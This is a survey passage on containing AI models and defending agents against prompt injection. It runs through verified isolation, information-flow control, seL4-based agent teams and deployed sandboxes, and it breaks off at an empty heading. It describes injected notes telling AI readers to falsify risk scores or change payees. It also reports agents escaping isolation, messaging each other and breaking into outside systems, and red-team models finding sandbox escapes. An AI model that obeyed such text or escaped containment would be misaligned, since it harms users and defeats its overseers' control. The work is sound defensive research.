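Experiments can test whether an operator is an effective check on the model. Persuasion experiments show how far an AI's text alone can influence people.

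*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations. In the main experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, AI moved their ratings by about 14 points, while elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours, moved them by about 8.

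One of the experiments bears on the low-bandwidth idea. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the human debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points to about 10 points, matching that of debaters who had received extra coaching.

The drop probably happened because the AI made fewer claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. The number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. The number of false claims a persuader made was almost unrelated to whether people thought it had made things up. An operator who reads a page of reasons for a risk score may therefore be easier to mislead than one who sees only the score.

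The AI also changed how much people donated. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

Among the people Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading does little to protect a plant, because an operator may act on a score within seconds.

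Influence is much weaker when the AI has to hide it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to versions of a chatbot that they used for everyday tasks. One version argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. After eight weeks, support for a specific proposal had moved by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

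The covert chatbot rarely found an opening, so it raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered it. This doesn't fully explain its weaker effect, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the arguments was still only about a fifth of the open conversation's. Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing mention is much weaker than a sustained argument. Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them.

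The plant's model has plenty of chances to influence the operator, because every score concerns a decision the operator is facing and the owner has asked the operator to look at the screen. But operators have training and other instruments, unlike most people discussing basic income. Experiments in which professionals receive advice about their own work are a closer guide.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

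Each suggestion was a single category, which carries less than three bits of information, and came with no argument. Short answers may prevent an elaborate deception, but readers can still rely on a wrong answer, even when the adviser is neither hostile nor persuasive. An owner could measure the same effect in a control-room simulator by mixing scores known to be wrong with correct ones and counting how often operators follow the wrong ones.

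### Advice that comes back later

Some of the model's influence may come long after it gives the advice. Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to keep no memory of earlier questions, because a system that carries information forward could pursue a plan over many answers. They note that feeding its outputs and new observations into the next question would turn it into an agent.

The plant does this without anyone intending it. The model posts a score, the operator responds, the controller acts, and the log records the result, which the model reads before posting its next score. Restarting the model each time clears its memory but not the log. The seL4 policy for the plant contains the same loop, from controller to model to console and back to the controller. The owner could break the loop only by keeping the effects of past advice out of the log, which would also make the model's scores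 less accurate.

Advice can also reach the valve more slowly, through training. Suppose the owner archives the scores, and two years later an engineer uses the archive to train a new program that adjusts the valve directly. The original reference graph correctly showed no path from the model to the valve when the owner drew it, but the archive has since created one.

Inspecting the archive may not be enough. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and trained a second model on the rest. The second model still acquired the trait when both models came from the same base model, but generally not when they came from different ones. An owner should therefore assume that the model can influence any program trained on the archive,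 and keep such programs away from the controller unless someone has examined them separately. The same applies to text that one AI agent leaves for another to read.

### What undecidability rules out

*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrián and colleagues, 2021) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm people. People sometimes cite it as proof of the broader claim that confinement is hopeless.

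The proof uses the same method as Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's result about access rights. For any program *T* and input *x*, we can build a program that runs *T* on *x* and then does something harmful. This program causes harm exactly when *T* finishes on *x*, and no algorithm can determine whether that happens for every program and input.

This does not affect the plant's isolation proofs. The reference graph is finite, and the integrity theorem covers every program the model could be, so neither requires predicting what the model will do. The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues also assumes that the program can carry out the harmful step once it reaches it. On a correctly configured seL4 system, a program without a capability for the valve can reach an instruction to open it, but the valve will not move.

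The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but it also permits a cautious one that rejects everything it can't prove harmless. Such a checker will block some harmless programs, as a guard with a strict threshold does.

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues more broadly that people can't fully control advanced AI. He focuses on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and describes confinement and similar limits on capability as temporary measures at best. He also grants that engineers can verify a simple fixed program, such as one that plays noughts and crosses, from its source code. The plant's model lies between these cases, because engineers can verify the software that confines it but not the model itself.

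Undecidability does become a practical problem if the model's advice is a program. Suppose the model writes a software update for the controller, and the operator installs it. The update runs with the controller's authority, outside the model's confinement, and no general method can determine whether it is safe. The owner can avoid this by restricting the model to scores and a fixed list of recommendations, or can accept only updates that come with a proof of safety.

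## 2023 to 2026: Isolation proofs applied to language-model agents

A language model produces only text. If it writes a software update or an order to open a valve, nothing happens until another program reads the text and acts on it. That program is ordinary software, so engineers can try to verify it as they would verify a kernel, without predicting what the model will write.

### How text becomes an action

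An AI agent combines a language model with software that lets the model use tools, such as programs that search files or make payments. Willison (2023) describes the usual mechanism in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. The developer tells the model to write a line in a special format whenever it needs a tool. Code outside the model scans each reply for that format, runs the tool and adds the result to the next prompt. This repeats until the model replies with ordinary text.

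Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, write the two halves of this loop as functions:

model: (conversation, list of tools) → tool request or reply

tool: (stored data, arguments) → (new stored data, result)

The stored data represents everything outside the conversation, and only tools change it. The model therefore has only the authority the loop gives it. Suppose the plant's owner turns the AI model into an agent with two tools, one that reads the log and one that posts a score. If the model writes a correctly formatted request to open the valve, a correct loop does nothing, because no such tool exists. If the owner adds a tool that runs any command on the computer, the model gains access to everything those commands can reach.

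Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in data lead the model to request something the user didn't want. An attacker might leave a note in the plant's maintenance records instructing any AI that reads it to report a low risk. Willison describes the most dangerous cases as confused deputy attacks, because the agent has authority that the attacker lacks.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

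Willison proposed using two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and chooses the tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them. If a user wants a summary of an email, the controller stores the email as `$VAR1` and the quarantined model's summary as `$VAR2`. Without reading the summary, the privileged model then instructs the controller to display `$VAR2`. Willison let the privileged model see the quarantined model's output only when it is an answer from a fixed list of categories, because the controller can check it.

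He called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants more complicated and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL fixes a further weakness. Willison (2025) gives an example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address, and text planted in the notes could make it return the attacker's address. The assistant would then follow the plan exactly and send the document to the attacker.

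In CaMeL, the privileged model writes the whole plan as a program in restricted Python, using only the user's request. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. If a recipient's address came from notes, for example, a policy can make the interpreter refuse to send a document there or ask the user first. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that someone has to write and maintain these policies, and that too many approval requests tire users out.

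FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and anything computed from untrusted data is also untrusted. Other labels record who may read the data. It is hard to tell which parts of a conversation influenced a model's reply, so the reply inherits the labels of the whole conversation. Before the agent loop runs a tool with serious consequences, it checks that the request is labeled trusted.

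Under these rules alone, reading one untrusted email would block every consequential action afterwards. FIDES therefore keeps untrusted results in variables, as Willison's controller does, and lets a quarantined model answer questions about them in a fixed format. A policy may accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted source because the answer carries at most one bit, which is too little to contain hidden instructions. However, that answer can still determine whether the valve moves.

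For confidentiality, Costa and colleagues proved a property called explicit secrecy. It requires that, for any given sequence of steps the agent might perform, the public part of the stored data afterward depends only on the public part beforehand. The property doesn't cover what an observer could learn from the agent's choice of sequence. They preferred it to noninterference, which would in practice forbid the agent from writing anything public after reading anything secret. Their proof also treats the model as deterministic and leaves out timing.

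They tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides attackers' instructions in the data that agents read. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that CaMeL and FIDES both assume the planner's model is trustworthy. They suit an owner who fears that an intruder has altered the plant's log, but do much less for one who fears the model itself. A hostile planner could respond to an innocent request with a harmful plan, which would still be labeled as trusted.

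Strict tracking can also make an agent much less useful. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) describe an agent that writes its complete plan before any tool runs and can't revise it. Checking the flow of information through each plan reduced successful attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark to zero. But it also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack, from 53% to 29%. Many legitimate tasks require acting on outside information, such as paying the amount on an invoice.

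### Letting the model do anything

An owner who doesn't trust the model needs a proof that holds whatever the model does. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, provide one for the software around an agent. They write it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and replace the model with a procedure that has no body. The verifier must assume this procedure may return any value of type Action, so it accepts the software only if the software is safe for every such value.

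The plant's agent might have two types of action, reading a page of the log and posting a score. In state *s*, the software receives an action *a*, produces an event *e* and moves to state *s*′. An event may be an outside effect or a record that the software rejected the action. The safety policy is a condition on each step, written Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′). The policy might require every posted score to be between 0 and 100 and allow at most 60 scores an hour. The hourly limit depends on the state, which must include a count of recent scores.

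The proof uses an abstract model of the software, M, and a more detailed one, I, each with its own version of the policy. It has two requirements:

- **Abstract safety:** every step of M satisfies Π_M, for every possible sequence of actions.
- **Refinement:** M and I start in matching states. Whenever I takes a step from a matching state, M can take a corresponding step with the same action, and the new states match. If M's step satisfies Π_M, then I's step satisfies Π_I.

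By the soundness theorem, every step of I then satisfies Π_I, whatever the model does. The proof constructs, for any run of I, a run of M with the same actions, one step at a time. Every step of M's run satisfies M's policy by the first requirement, so every step of I's run satisfies Π_I by the second. The proof doesn't depend on how the model chose the actions, so it also holds for a more capable model.

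This policy concerns single steps, so refinement preserves it, whereas refinement can break noninterference. The theorem can show that the model never sends the valve a command through this software, which supports the authority claim. But unlike a proof of noninterference, it can't show that the controller behaves identically whatever the model does.

#### Effect exclusivity

The theorem covers only the events in the formal model. To apply it to a real system, Moon and Varshney assume effect exclusivity, which means that the agent can affect the outside world only through the modelled interface. If the agent's process can also open a network connection to the plant's controller, a fault in the surrounding software might let the language model use that connection without contradicting the theorem. Faults in the Python runtime, the operating system and the hardware are also outside the theorem.

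An isolation kernel could supply much of this missing assumption. If the agent's process runs on a verified configuration of seL4, with read access to the log page and write access to the score page, then by the integrity theorem it can't change anything outside its own memory except the score page, even if its software is faulty. The kernel doesn't check what the process writes to the score page, but the Dafny proof could limit that.

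Moon and Varshney also recommend combining their method with isolation, but they rate isolation by processes or capabilities as only empirically supported. That rating is fair for Linux containers but not for seL4's verified configurations.

#### A verified framework

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a minimal framework for building agents. Its interface has four types of action. The policy lets the agent read only files inside a chosen folder, use only approved tools, and take a limited number of steps. Dafny translates the verified program into Python. The owner must still trust Dafny's verifier and compiler, and the code that turns the model's raw text into a typed action.

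An approved list controls which tools the agent can use, but not what each tool does. If it includes a tool that runs arbitrary commands, the guarantee is only as strong as the limits on those commands. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend narrow interfaces. An agent that can only post a number is far easier to contain than one that can write commands.

Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny checked them. Each final check took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. The step that writes the safety property has no access to the program's code, because a specification that merely redescribes the program would be easy to satisfy. The system also deliberately weakens parts of each proof and confirms that Dafny rejects the result.

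One faulty specification still passed every check. In a comparison run, the specification writer could see the code, but the template had no field for the program's sensitive data. The writer left the nearest equivalent field empty, so the safety condition was true because it applied to nothing. Similarly, "every recorded valve command is safe" is true of a system that never records valve commands. Moon and Varshney say a further check is necessary. Until one exists, somebody has to read the specification, as with an seL4 access policy.

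### Noninterference when the model's replies are random

Moon and Varshney's policy limits each action but doesn't track how data influences later actions. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) address this with the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents. They proved a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including programs that prompt a model for code and then run it.

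A program in the calculus can send a prompt, receive a reply, clear a conversation, or make a temporary copy of one. Developers can use these operations to build Willison's two-model design or a different one. As in FIDES, every value has a label, and a reply inherits the label of its conversation. Code in the reply also runs under that label. If a model reads an untrusted document and then writes hostile code, everything the code computes is labeled untrusted, and a tool that requires trusted input will reject those results.

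Their theorem has two qualifiers, "probabilistic" and "termination-insensitive".

#### Comparing probabilities

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent may give different answers to the same input. Comparing two runs therefore can't show whether an untrusted document changed the result. Probabilistic noninterference compares the probability of each result instead. Let μ and ν be the probability distributions over trusted results when the program reads two different untrusted documents. The strict version requires μ = ν.

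The agent may still make a bad choice by chance, as the paper acknowledges. The theorem shows only that an untrusted document can't make a trusted result more or less likely, apart from the exception for programs that don't finish. It also assumes that a reply depends only on the current conversation. If the model's vendor kept a memory shared between conversations, clearing a conversation might not remove its influence.

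#### Programs that don't finish

Untrusted data can affect whether a program runs forever and whether it stops because a label check fails. Preventing this would make the language much more restrictive, so Garby and colleagues use a weaker requirement. There must be a single set of probabilities, ω, that add up to at most 1 and satisfy μ ≤ ω and ν ≤ ω for every result.

Suppose an agent recommends either holding the plant's flow steady or cutting it:

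| Document the agent reads | Hold | Cut | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The smallest possible ω takes the larger probability in each of the first two columns, 0.9 and 0.1. These sum to 1, so the two rows meet the requirement. If document B instead gave 0.7 for hold and 0.2 for cut, the larger values would sum to 1.1, and the program would violate the property.

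Garby and colleagues also proved a limit on the difference that remains. Let div(μ) be the probability that the program gives no result, and measure the distance between μ and ν as half the sum of their differences. Then

distance(μ, ν) ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2.

In the table, both sides equal 0.15. If the program always finishes, the right side is zero and the two sets of probabilities must be identical. If it fails half the time with each document, the distance could be as large as 0.5.

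The concession matters to the plant's owner because anyone who can stop the agent from finishing can suppress a warning. Small leaks can also add up if other software keeps restarting the agent. Garby and colleagues found gaps of this general type in CaMeL that could let information bypass the tracking, including through ordinary code outside the tracked part of the system.

#### The proof and the escape hatch

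The proof constructs ω using a modified version of program execution. As soon as part of a computation gets a label the observer may not see, the modified version skips that part and substitutes an empty value. It never uses the data that differs between the two inputs, so it gives the same probabilities for both. Skipping work also can't make the program less likely to finish, so the modified version's probabilities are at least as high as μ and ν for every result, as the definition of ω requires.

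Lean, a proof assistant, checked the proof. The program that runs the agents is also written in Lean, and another checked theorem connects it to the calculus. This connects the proof to the running software more closely than most work on agents does, although the proof does not cover the code that contacts the model over the network.

Useful agents sometimes have to act on untrusted data, so the calculus includes an instruction called `endorse`, which relabels untrusted data as trusted. Garby and colleagues proved that endorsing data can't weaken the protection of secrets. But the plant's owner needs integrity, which endorsement relaxes. The theorem gives the plant full protection only if the program contains no endorsements. Otherwise, someone has to examine each one.

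Garby and colleagues tested an agent written in the calculus on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with three models. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. Without attacks, the agent completed 65% to 75% of its tasks, compared with 37.5% for CaMeL with its policies on. Both successful attacks involved the same case, in which the user asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file that the attacker had replaced. Turning off endorsement blocked this attack, but the share of completed tasks fell to 54% and 63% for the two retested models.

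The tracking was tested less thoroughly than the figure of 1,296 suggests, because about two thirds of the attacks needed a tool that the plan for the user's task would never include. Planning before reading untrusted data generally stops those attacks without any tracking, so the remaining third are a better test of the tracking.

### Checking the agent's code before it runs

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check an agent's code before it runs, whereas labels track data while a program runs. The agent writes programs in a restricted form of Scala 3, and the compiler records which capabilities each piece of code might use. For example, a function of type `String ->{f} Unit` takes text, returns nothing and may use the capability `f`. A function of type `String -> Unit` is not allowed to use any capabilities.

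The plant's owner could require the agent's scoring code to have the type `Log -> Score`. The compiler would then reject the code if it used a capability for the valve, even if that capability was available elsewhere in the program. A reference graph shows which capabilities a program holds, while these types limit which ones each part may use.

Odersky and colleagues designed TACIT mainly to protect secrets. It puts secret data in a wrapper that accepts only functions with no capabilities. An agent can ask for a summary of a secret file, but its code can't print the summary or send it anywhere. Unlike CaMeL and FIDES, TACIT treats the planner's model as potentially hostile. It relies on a separate local model to read the secrets.

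In 131 trials with each of two models, no secret appeared in the agent's output when TACIT used the wrapper. Without the wrapper, the secrets stayed out of the output in 98.5% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 91.6% with MiniMax M2.5. Agents performed about as well when they wrote Scala as when they made ordinary tool requests. On simulated customer service tasks, three models did 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points better with Scala. On a set of software repair tasks, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% with Scala and 43.3% with ordinary tool requests.

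*Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) uses Lean to prove type safety for a formal calculus that extends this way of checking capabilities. TACIT still depends on the Scala compiler, its own library and the runtime being correct. It doesn't cover leaks through timing or termination. It also doesn't check outside programs that the agent starts, so an approved command that can contact the plant's controller would bypass the checks.

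### Agents that remember

Agents often save information for later tasks, so untrusted text can also reach them through memory. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) protects an agent's memory with a confirmation gate. The agent can refer to untrusted memories but can't read them until a person or another model has seen and approved the exact text.

Their theorem compares two runs with the same user input, the same random choices and the same schedule, but different untrusted memories. Let DT be the complete record of what the gate displayed and what the reviewer decided, and let Beh be everything the agent does. Then

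if DT is the same in both runs, Beh is the same in both runs.

This resembles the controller claim, which holds the operator's commands fixed. Both proofs show that all influence passes through a channel someone can inspect, but not that this person will decide well.

An approval also lasts longer than a reviewer might expect, because it is tied to an exact value and a particular tool but not limited to one purpose or period. If someone approves a bank account number for one payment, the number could appear in a later payment without another confirmation.

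### A team of agents on seL4

All these designs depend on an operating system to stop the agent from bypassing them. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) uses the kernel itself to control which tools and other agents each agent can reach. The main example is a team of agents that pays a small company's suppliers. An email agent reads invoices, an invoice agent checks them, an approval agent approves payments, and a payment agent makes them. A coordinator divides up the work and maintains the bank's list of payees.

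Each agent and each tool is a separate Microkit component. An agent calls a tool through a channel, and the kernel blocks the call if the agent has no capability for that channel. The bank has four functions, each with its own channel, so the payment agent can make a payment but can't approve one.

Agents hand work to each other through pairs of shared memory regions. One agent can write to the first region and only read the second, and the other has the opposite rights. When an agent calls a tool, the kernel attaches a badge, a number that identifies the caller. A bank can therefore record which agent approved a payment without relying on the name the agent gives.

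Each agent also has its own budget of processor time. Tools run on the caller's budget, so an agent that floods the bank with requests uses up only its own time. If an agent tries to write to memory it may only read, the kernel stops it and notifies a supervisor program, which keeps it stopped while the other agents continue.

The language model runs elsewhere. A relay program on the host computer, outside seL4, passes each agent's conversation to the model and returns the reply.

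#### Checking the team before it starts

A Microkit system's channels never change, so Alhindi can use the system's capDL description and memory layout to check in advance whether agents that look safe individually are dangerous in combination.

The check extends Meta's Rule of Two, a guideline under which an agent may combine at most two of these abilities: reading untrusted input, getting at private data, and making changes or sending information out. An agent with all three could let an attacker misuse the private data.

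To apply the rule to a team, the check draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can pass text to the second, either through shared memory or through a tool that one writes to and the other reads. Let R(U) be all the agents that untrusted text can reach along these arrows, and R(P) all those that private data can reach. The team fails if

some agent in R(U) ∩ R(P) can change something or send information out.

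The payments team gave these results:

| Agent | What it can do | Alone | In the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Read supplier emails | Passes | Passes |
| Invoice | Read company records, write to the ledger | Passes | Fails |
| Coordinator | Read the bank's status, change payees, write to the ledger, stop agents | Passes | Fails |
| Approval | Read company records, approve payments, write to the ledger | Passes | Fails |
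| Payment | Read the bank's status, make payments, write to the ledger | Passes | Fails |

The ledger, a shared record of the team's work, causes part of the problem. The invoice agent writes notes there after dealing with the email agent, and the approval and payment agents read them.

This check derives its bound from the topology, so it doesn't show whether a particular model would pass the text on. Alhindi tested that separately with a supplier's email that contained a genuine invoice and a request for any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. In 40 runs, the request reached the coordinator 23 times, and the coordinator changed the account 7 times. No money went to the attacker during the test, because the earlier approvals used the old account, but the next payment would have gone to the new one.

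Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a parser, an ordinary program that extracts the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. The new team passed the check. In another 40 runs, no part of the note reached any agent and no account changed.

This result holds only if the parser works correctly. The check assumes that the parser's output is safe, so it would still pass the team if a faulty parser let extra text through. Even a correct parser can't tell whether an invoice is genuine. If the AI model needs only pressures and flow rates, the plant's owner could use the same remedy by removing free text from the log before the model reads it.

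#### Limiting one agent's tools

Alhindi also ran AgentDojo's banking and workplace messaging tasks, repeating each of 249 attacked cases three times. When the agent ran on seL4 with access to every function, attacks succeeded in 48% of runs, close to the 52% without seL4. When it had access only to the functions its task needed, attacks succeeded in 7% of runs. The model received the same list of functions in both seL4 versions, and the kernel refused 2,095 calls to functions the agent couldn't access.

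Refusals directly caused most of the drop, but not all of it. Of the 358 attacks that had succeeded with full access, the kernel stopped 233 by refusing a call they needed. Another 90 failed without such a refusal, for instance because the model didn't follow the hidden instruction that time. The other 35 succeeded again, and so did 17 attacks that had failed with full access.

A model may fail to carry out an attack only because it misunderstands it, so Alhindi replaced the model with a script that did everything the attacker wanted. With full access, the script succeeded in 248 of the 249 cases. With limited access, the kernel blocked 181 of those 248, or 73%. The remaining 67 needed only functions that the user's own task also needed. The 73% figure is much less reassuring than the drop from 48% to 7%, but it is more useful to an owner who assumes the model is hostile.

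The limits may also have made the agent less useful. Without an attack, it completed 58% of its tasks with the limits and 68% with every function available. Alhindi found no statistically significant difference, but with only 37 tasks, the test could easily have missed a real one.

#### What the experiments don't establish

The agents ran on an emulated 64-bit Arm computer with a debug version of seL4's mixed-criticality configuration, a setup that no isolation proof covers. None of the attacks in the tests targeted the kernel, so the results measure the benefit of giving an agent fewer functions. A correct filter in ordinary software would have produced similar figures, but a verified kernel gives stronger evidence that an agent can't get around the filter.

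The relay is a larger gap. It runs on the host computer, where it holds the key to the model service and has access to every conversation. The team check's graph has no arrows for the relay, so a faulty relay could carry text from the email agent's conversation to the payment agent without the graph showing that flow. Alhindi suggests moving the relay into a virtual machine on seL4, which would bring its network access into the system description. The relay would still handle every agent's conversation, so the owner would have to trust it or give each agent a separate relay.

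All the agents used gpt-4o-mini, and Alhindi ran only two of AgentDojo's four task groups. The limited agent received exactly the functions in the benchmark's solution to each task. Somebody who had to choose functions before knowing the task would probably allow extra ones, and more attacks would succeed. The team check requires a fixed set of agents, so it doesn't apply to agents that create new ones while they run.

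Even on a fully verified system, a capability determines only which function an agent may call, not whether a particular call is right. About half of the attacks that still succeeded against the limited agent used the bank's payment function, which the user's task needed, to send money to the attacker. Alhindi suggests adding a trusted component, which no agent can bypass, to check the details of each call. It could apply a rule like CaMeL's and refuse a payment if the recipient's account number came from an email.

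## 2017 to 2026: Isolation in deployed AI systems, as claimed and as tested

Few AI systems run on a verified kernel. Developers usually put them in a sandbox, a restricted environment that relies on ordinary, unverified software. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) considered what a sandbox would need to hold an AI at least as capable as its developers. They saw containment as a temporary way to test such an AI safely while researchers made the AI itself trustworthy.

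They sorted containment measures by how much they hinder research:

| Level | Burden on researchers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Small enough to accept without expecting a breakthrough | Virtual machines, firewalls, software sandboxes |
| Medium | Costs stay within the same order of magnitude | Constant outside supervision, emulating each processor instruction, special hardware |
| Heavy | Severe limits on speed and usefulness | A few yes-or-no answers, computing on encrypted data, a very inaccessible data centre |

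Babcock and colleagues expected competition to keep most developers from using heavy containment. The plant's owner can use it more easily, because a model that only posts a risk score doesn't need long answers or an internet connection.

Babcock and colleagues found that every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they looked at had had a critical flaw in the previous two years. They recommended combining several dissimilar tools, so that no single flaw would release the AI, and adding alarms to detect an AI that had broken through one layer before it got through the next. An air gap would not be enough, because an AI behind one could still tamper with its monitoring software or its test results. Their list of containment mechanisms runs from air gaps to emulators but doesn't include a verified kernel, although the seL4 isolation proofs were already four years old.

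### How Anthropic contains Claude

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a different arrangement for each of three products:

- **claude.ai**, the chat service, runs the model's code on Anthropic's servers, in a container that it deletes after the session. A program called gVisor stands between the code and the server's operating system.
- **Claude Code**, a programming agent, works on the user's own computer. The operating system lets it read files but write only inside the project folder, and blocks its network access by default.
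- **Claude Cowork**, an agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can reach only the folders the user has shared.

Anthropic reports that standard isolation components, such as gVisor and the virtual machine software, have been dependable, while a proxy that its own engineers wrote failed. The proxy checked where Cowork's outgoing traffic was going and approved connections to Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs, but it did not check whose account would receive the data. An outsider showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload a user's documents to an attacker's account. The proxy now accepts only requests that belong to the user's own session.

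A verified kernel would not have prevented this leak, because the data left through an approved channel. Anthropic's engineers concluded that approving a destination grants access to every function available there. Miller and Shapiro's distinction between permission and authority leads to the same conclusion.

Human approval also performed badly. Users of Claude Code approved about 93% of the actions it asked to take, and paid less attention as the requests accumulated. Plant operators who must confirm every recommendation will probably tire in the same way. The sandbox cut the number of Claude Code's requests by 84%. In an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt, and the agent sent out secret credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

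Anthropic has also given up some isolation for reliability. At first the whole Cowork agent ran inside a virtual machine, so the product didn't work when the virtual machine failed to start. The engineers then moved the agent's main loop outside the virtual machine and kept only the execution of the agent's code inside it. Anthropic says this had little effect on security, but it published no test of that claim.

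### The July 2026 incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI turned off some of its models' safeguards to measure how well the models could attack software. OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated". The agents had no direct internet access, but could use one internal service that supplied the software packages they needed. OpenAI also meant most of its agents to work separately from one another, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026).

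Both kinds of isolation depended on the package service doing nothing except supplying packages. But agents also used it to exchange messages and reach the internet. Without being told to, they then broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to their test.

OpenAI traced the first message between agents to 12 May and the first unintended internet access to 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this activity at the time, but the leaders who handled a security problem with the service in early July did not know how much the activity mattered. They had the service rebuilt, and the tests resumed. An alert on 19 July led investigators to the agents' activity.

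A reference graph would have shown the weakness in advance. Every agent was connected to the package service, and the service was connected to the internet, so there was a path from each agent to the internet and another between any two agents. Isolation therefore depended on how the service behaved, and nobody had proved anything about its code. The plant's old scheduling program presents the same risk.

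OpenAI withdrew the model mainly responsible, delayed training runs, and began building stricter sandboxes and expanding its monitoring. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release.

These changes did not prevent a second failure. On 20 September, an agent in training gained limited internet access through a configuration mistake. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. The company then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the upgrades since July were insufficient.

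### OpenAI's measures in November 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), gives the details. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust training alone to make a model safe. Frontier models train without an internet connection, inside a sandbox that limits what the model may do, a virtual machine around the sandbox, and a network boundary around the whole cluster.

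A central system can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. If the central system fails, the models stop too. The system limits how long a model can cause harm, but not what the model can do before it stops. In the plant, 35 seconds might be long enough to open the valve fully.

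OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continually attack the containment. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, reports that they found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. OpenAI strengthened its defences before it resumed training. Publishing these findings makes the test more credible, but the findings also show that several barriers engineers had thought sound were not. If the next round finds nothing, the engineers still won't know whether a stronger model would.

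The company's plan for more formal evidence is the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI. The evidence in a safety case could include a machine-checked proof but doesn't have to.

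None of the measures that the two companies describe comes with a proof:

| Measure | Kind of public evidence | What the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: standard containers and virtual machines | Experience in use | No reported failure of these components in its products |
| Anthropic: control of outgoing traffic | Test by an outsider | Found a leak, which Anthropic fixed |
| Anthropic: approval by users | Measurement | Users approved about 93% of requests |
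| OpenAI: no internet during frontier training | Statement | The company's description of its set-up |
| OpenAI: attacks by its own models | Test | Found several ways out, before OpenAI strengthened its defences |
| OpenAI: halt within 35 seconds | Statement | The company's own figure |
| OpenAI: safety cases | Statement of intent | Early guidelines |

Virtual machines held for Anthropic, but its evidence comes mostly from ordinary use of its products. They did not hold in OpenAI's test, in which the company set its strongest models to search for a way out and gave them a great deal of computing power. OpenAI's test is the better guide for an owner who assumes the worst of the AI model.

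### Checking the container's code

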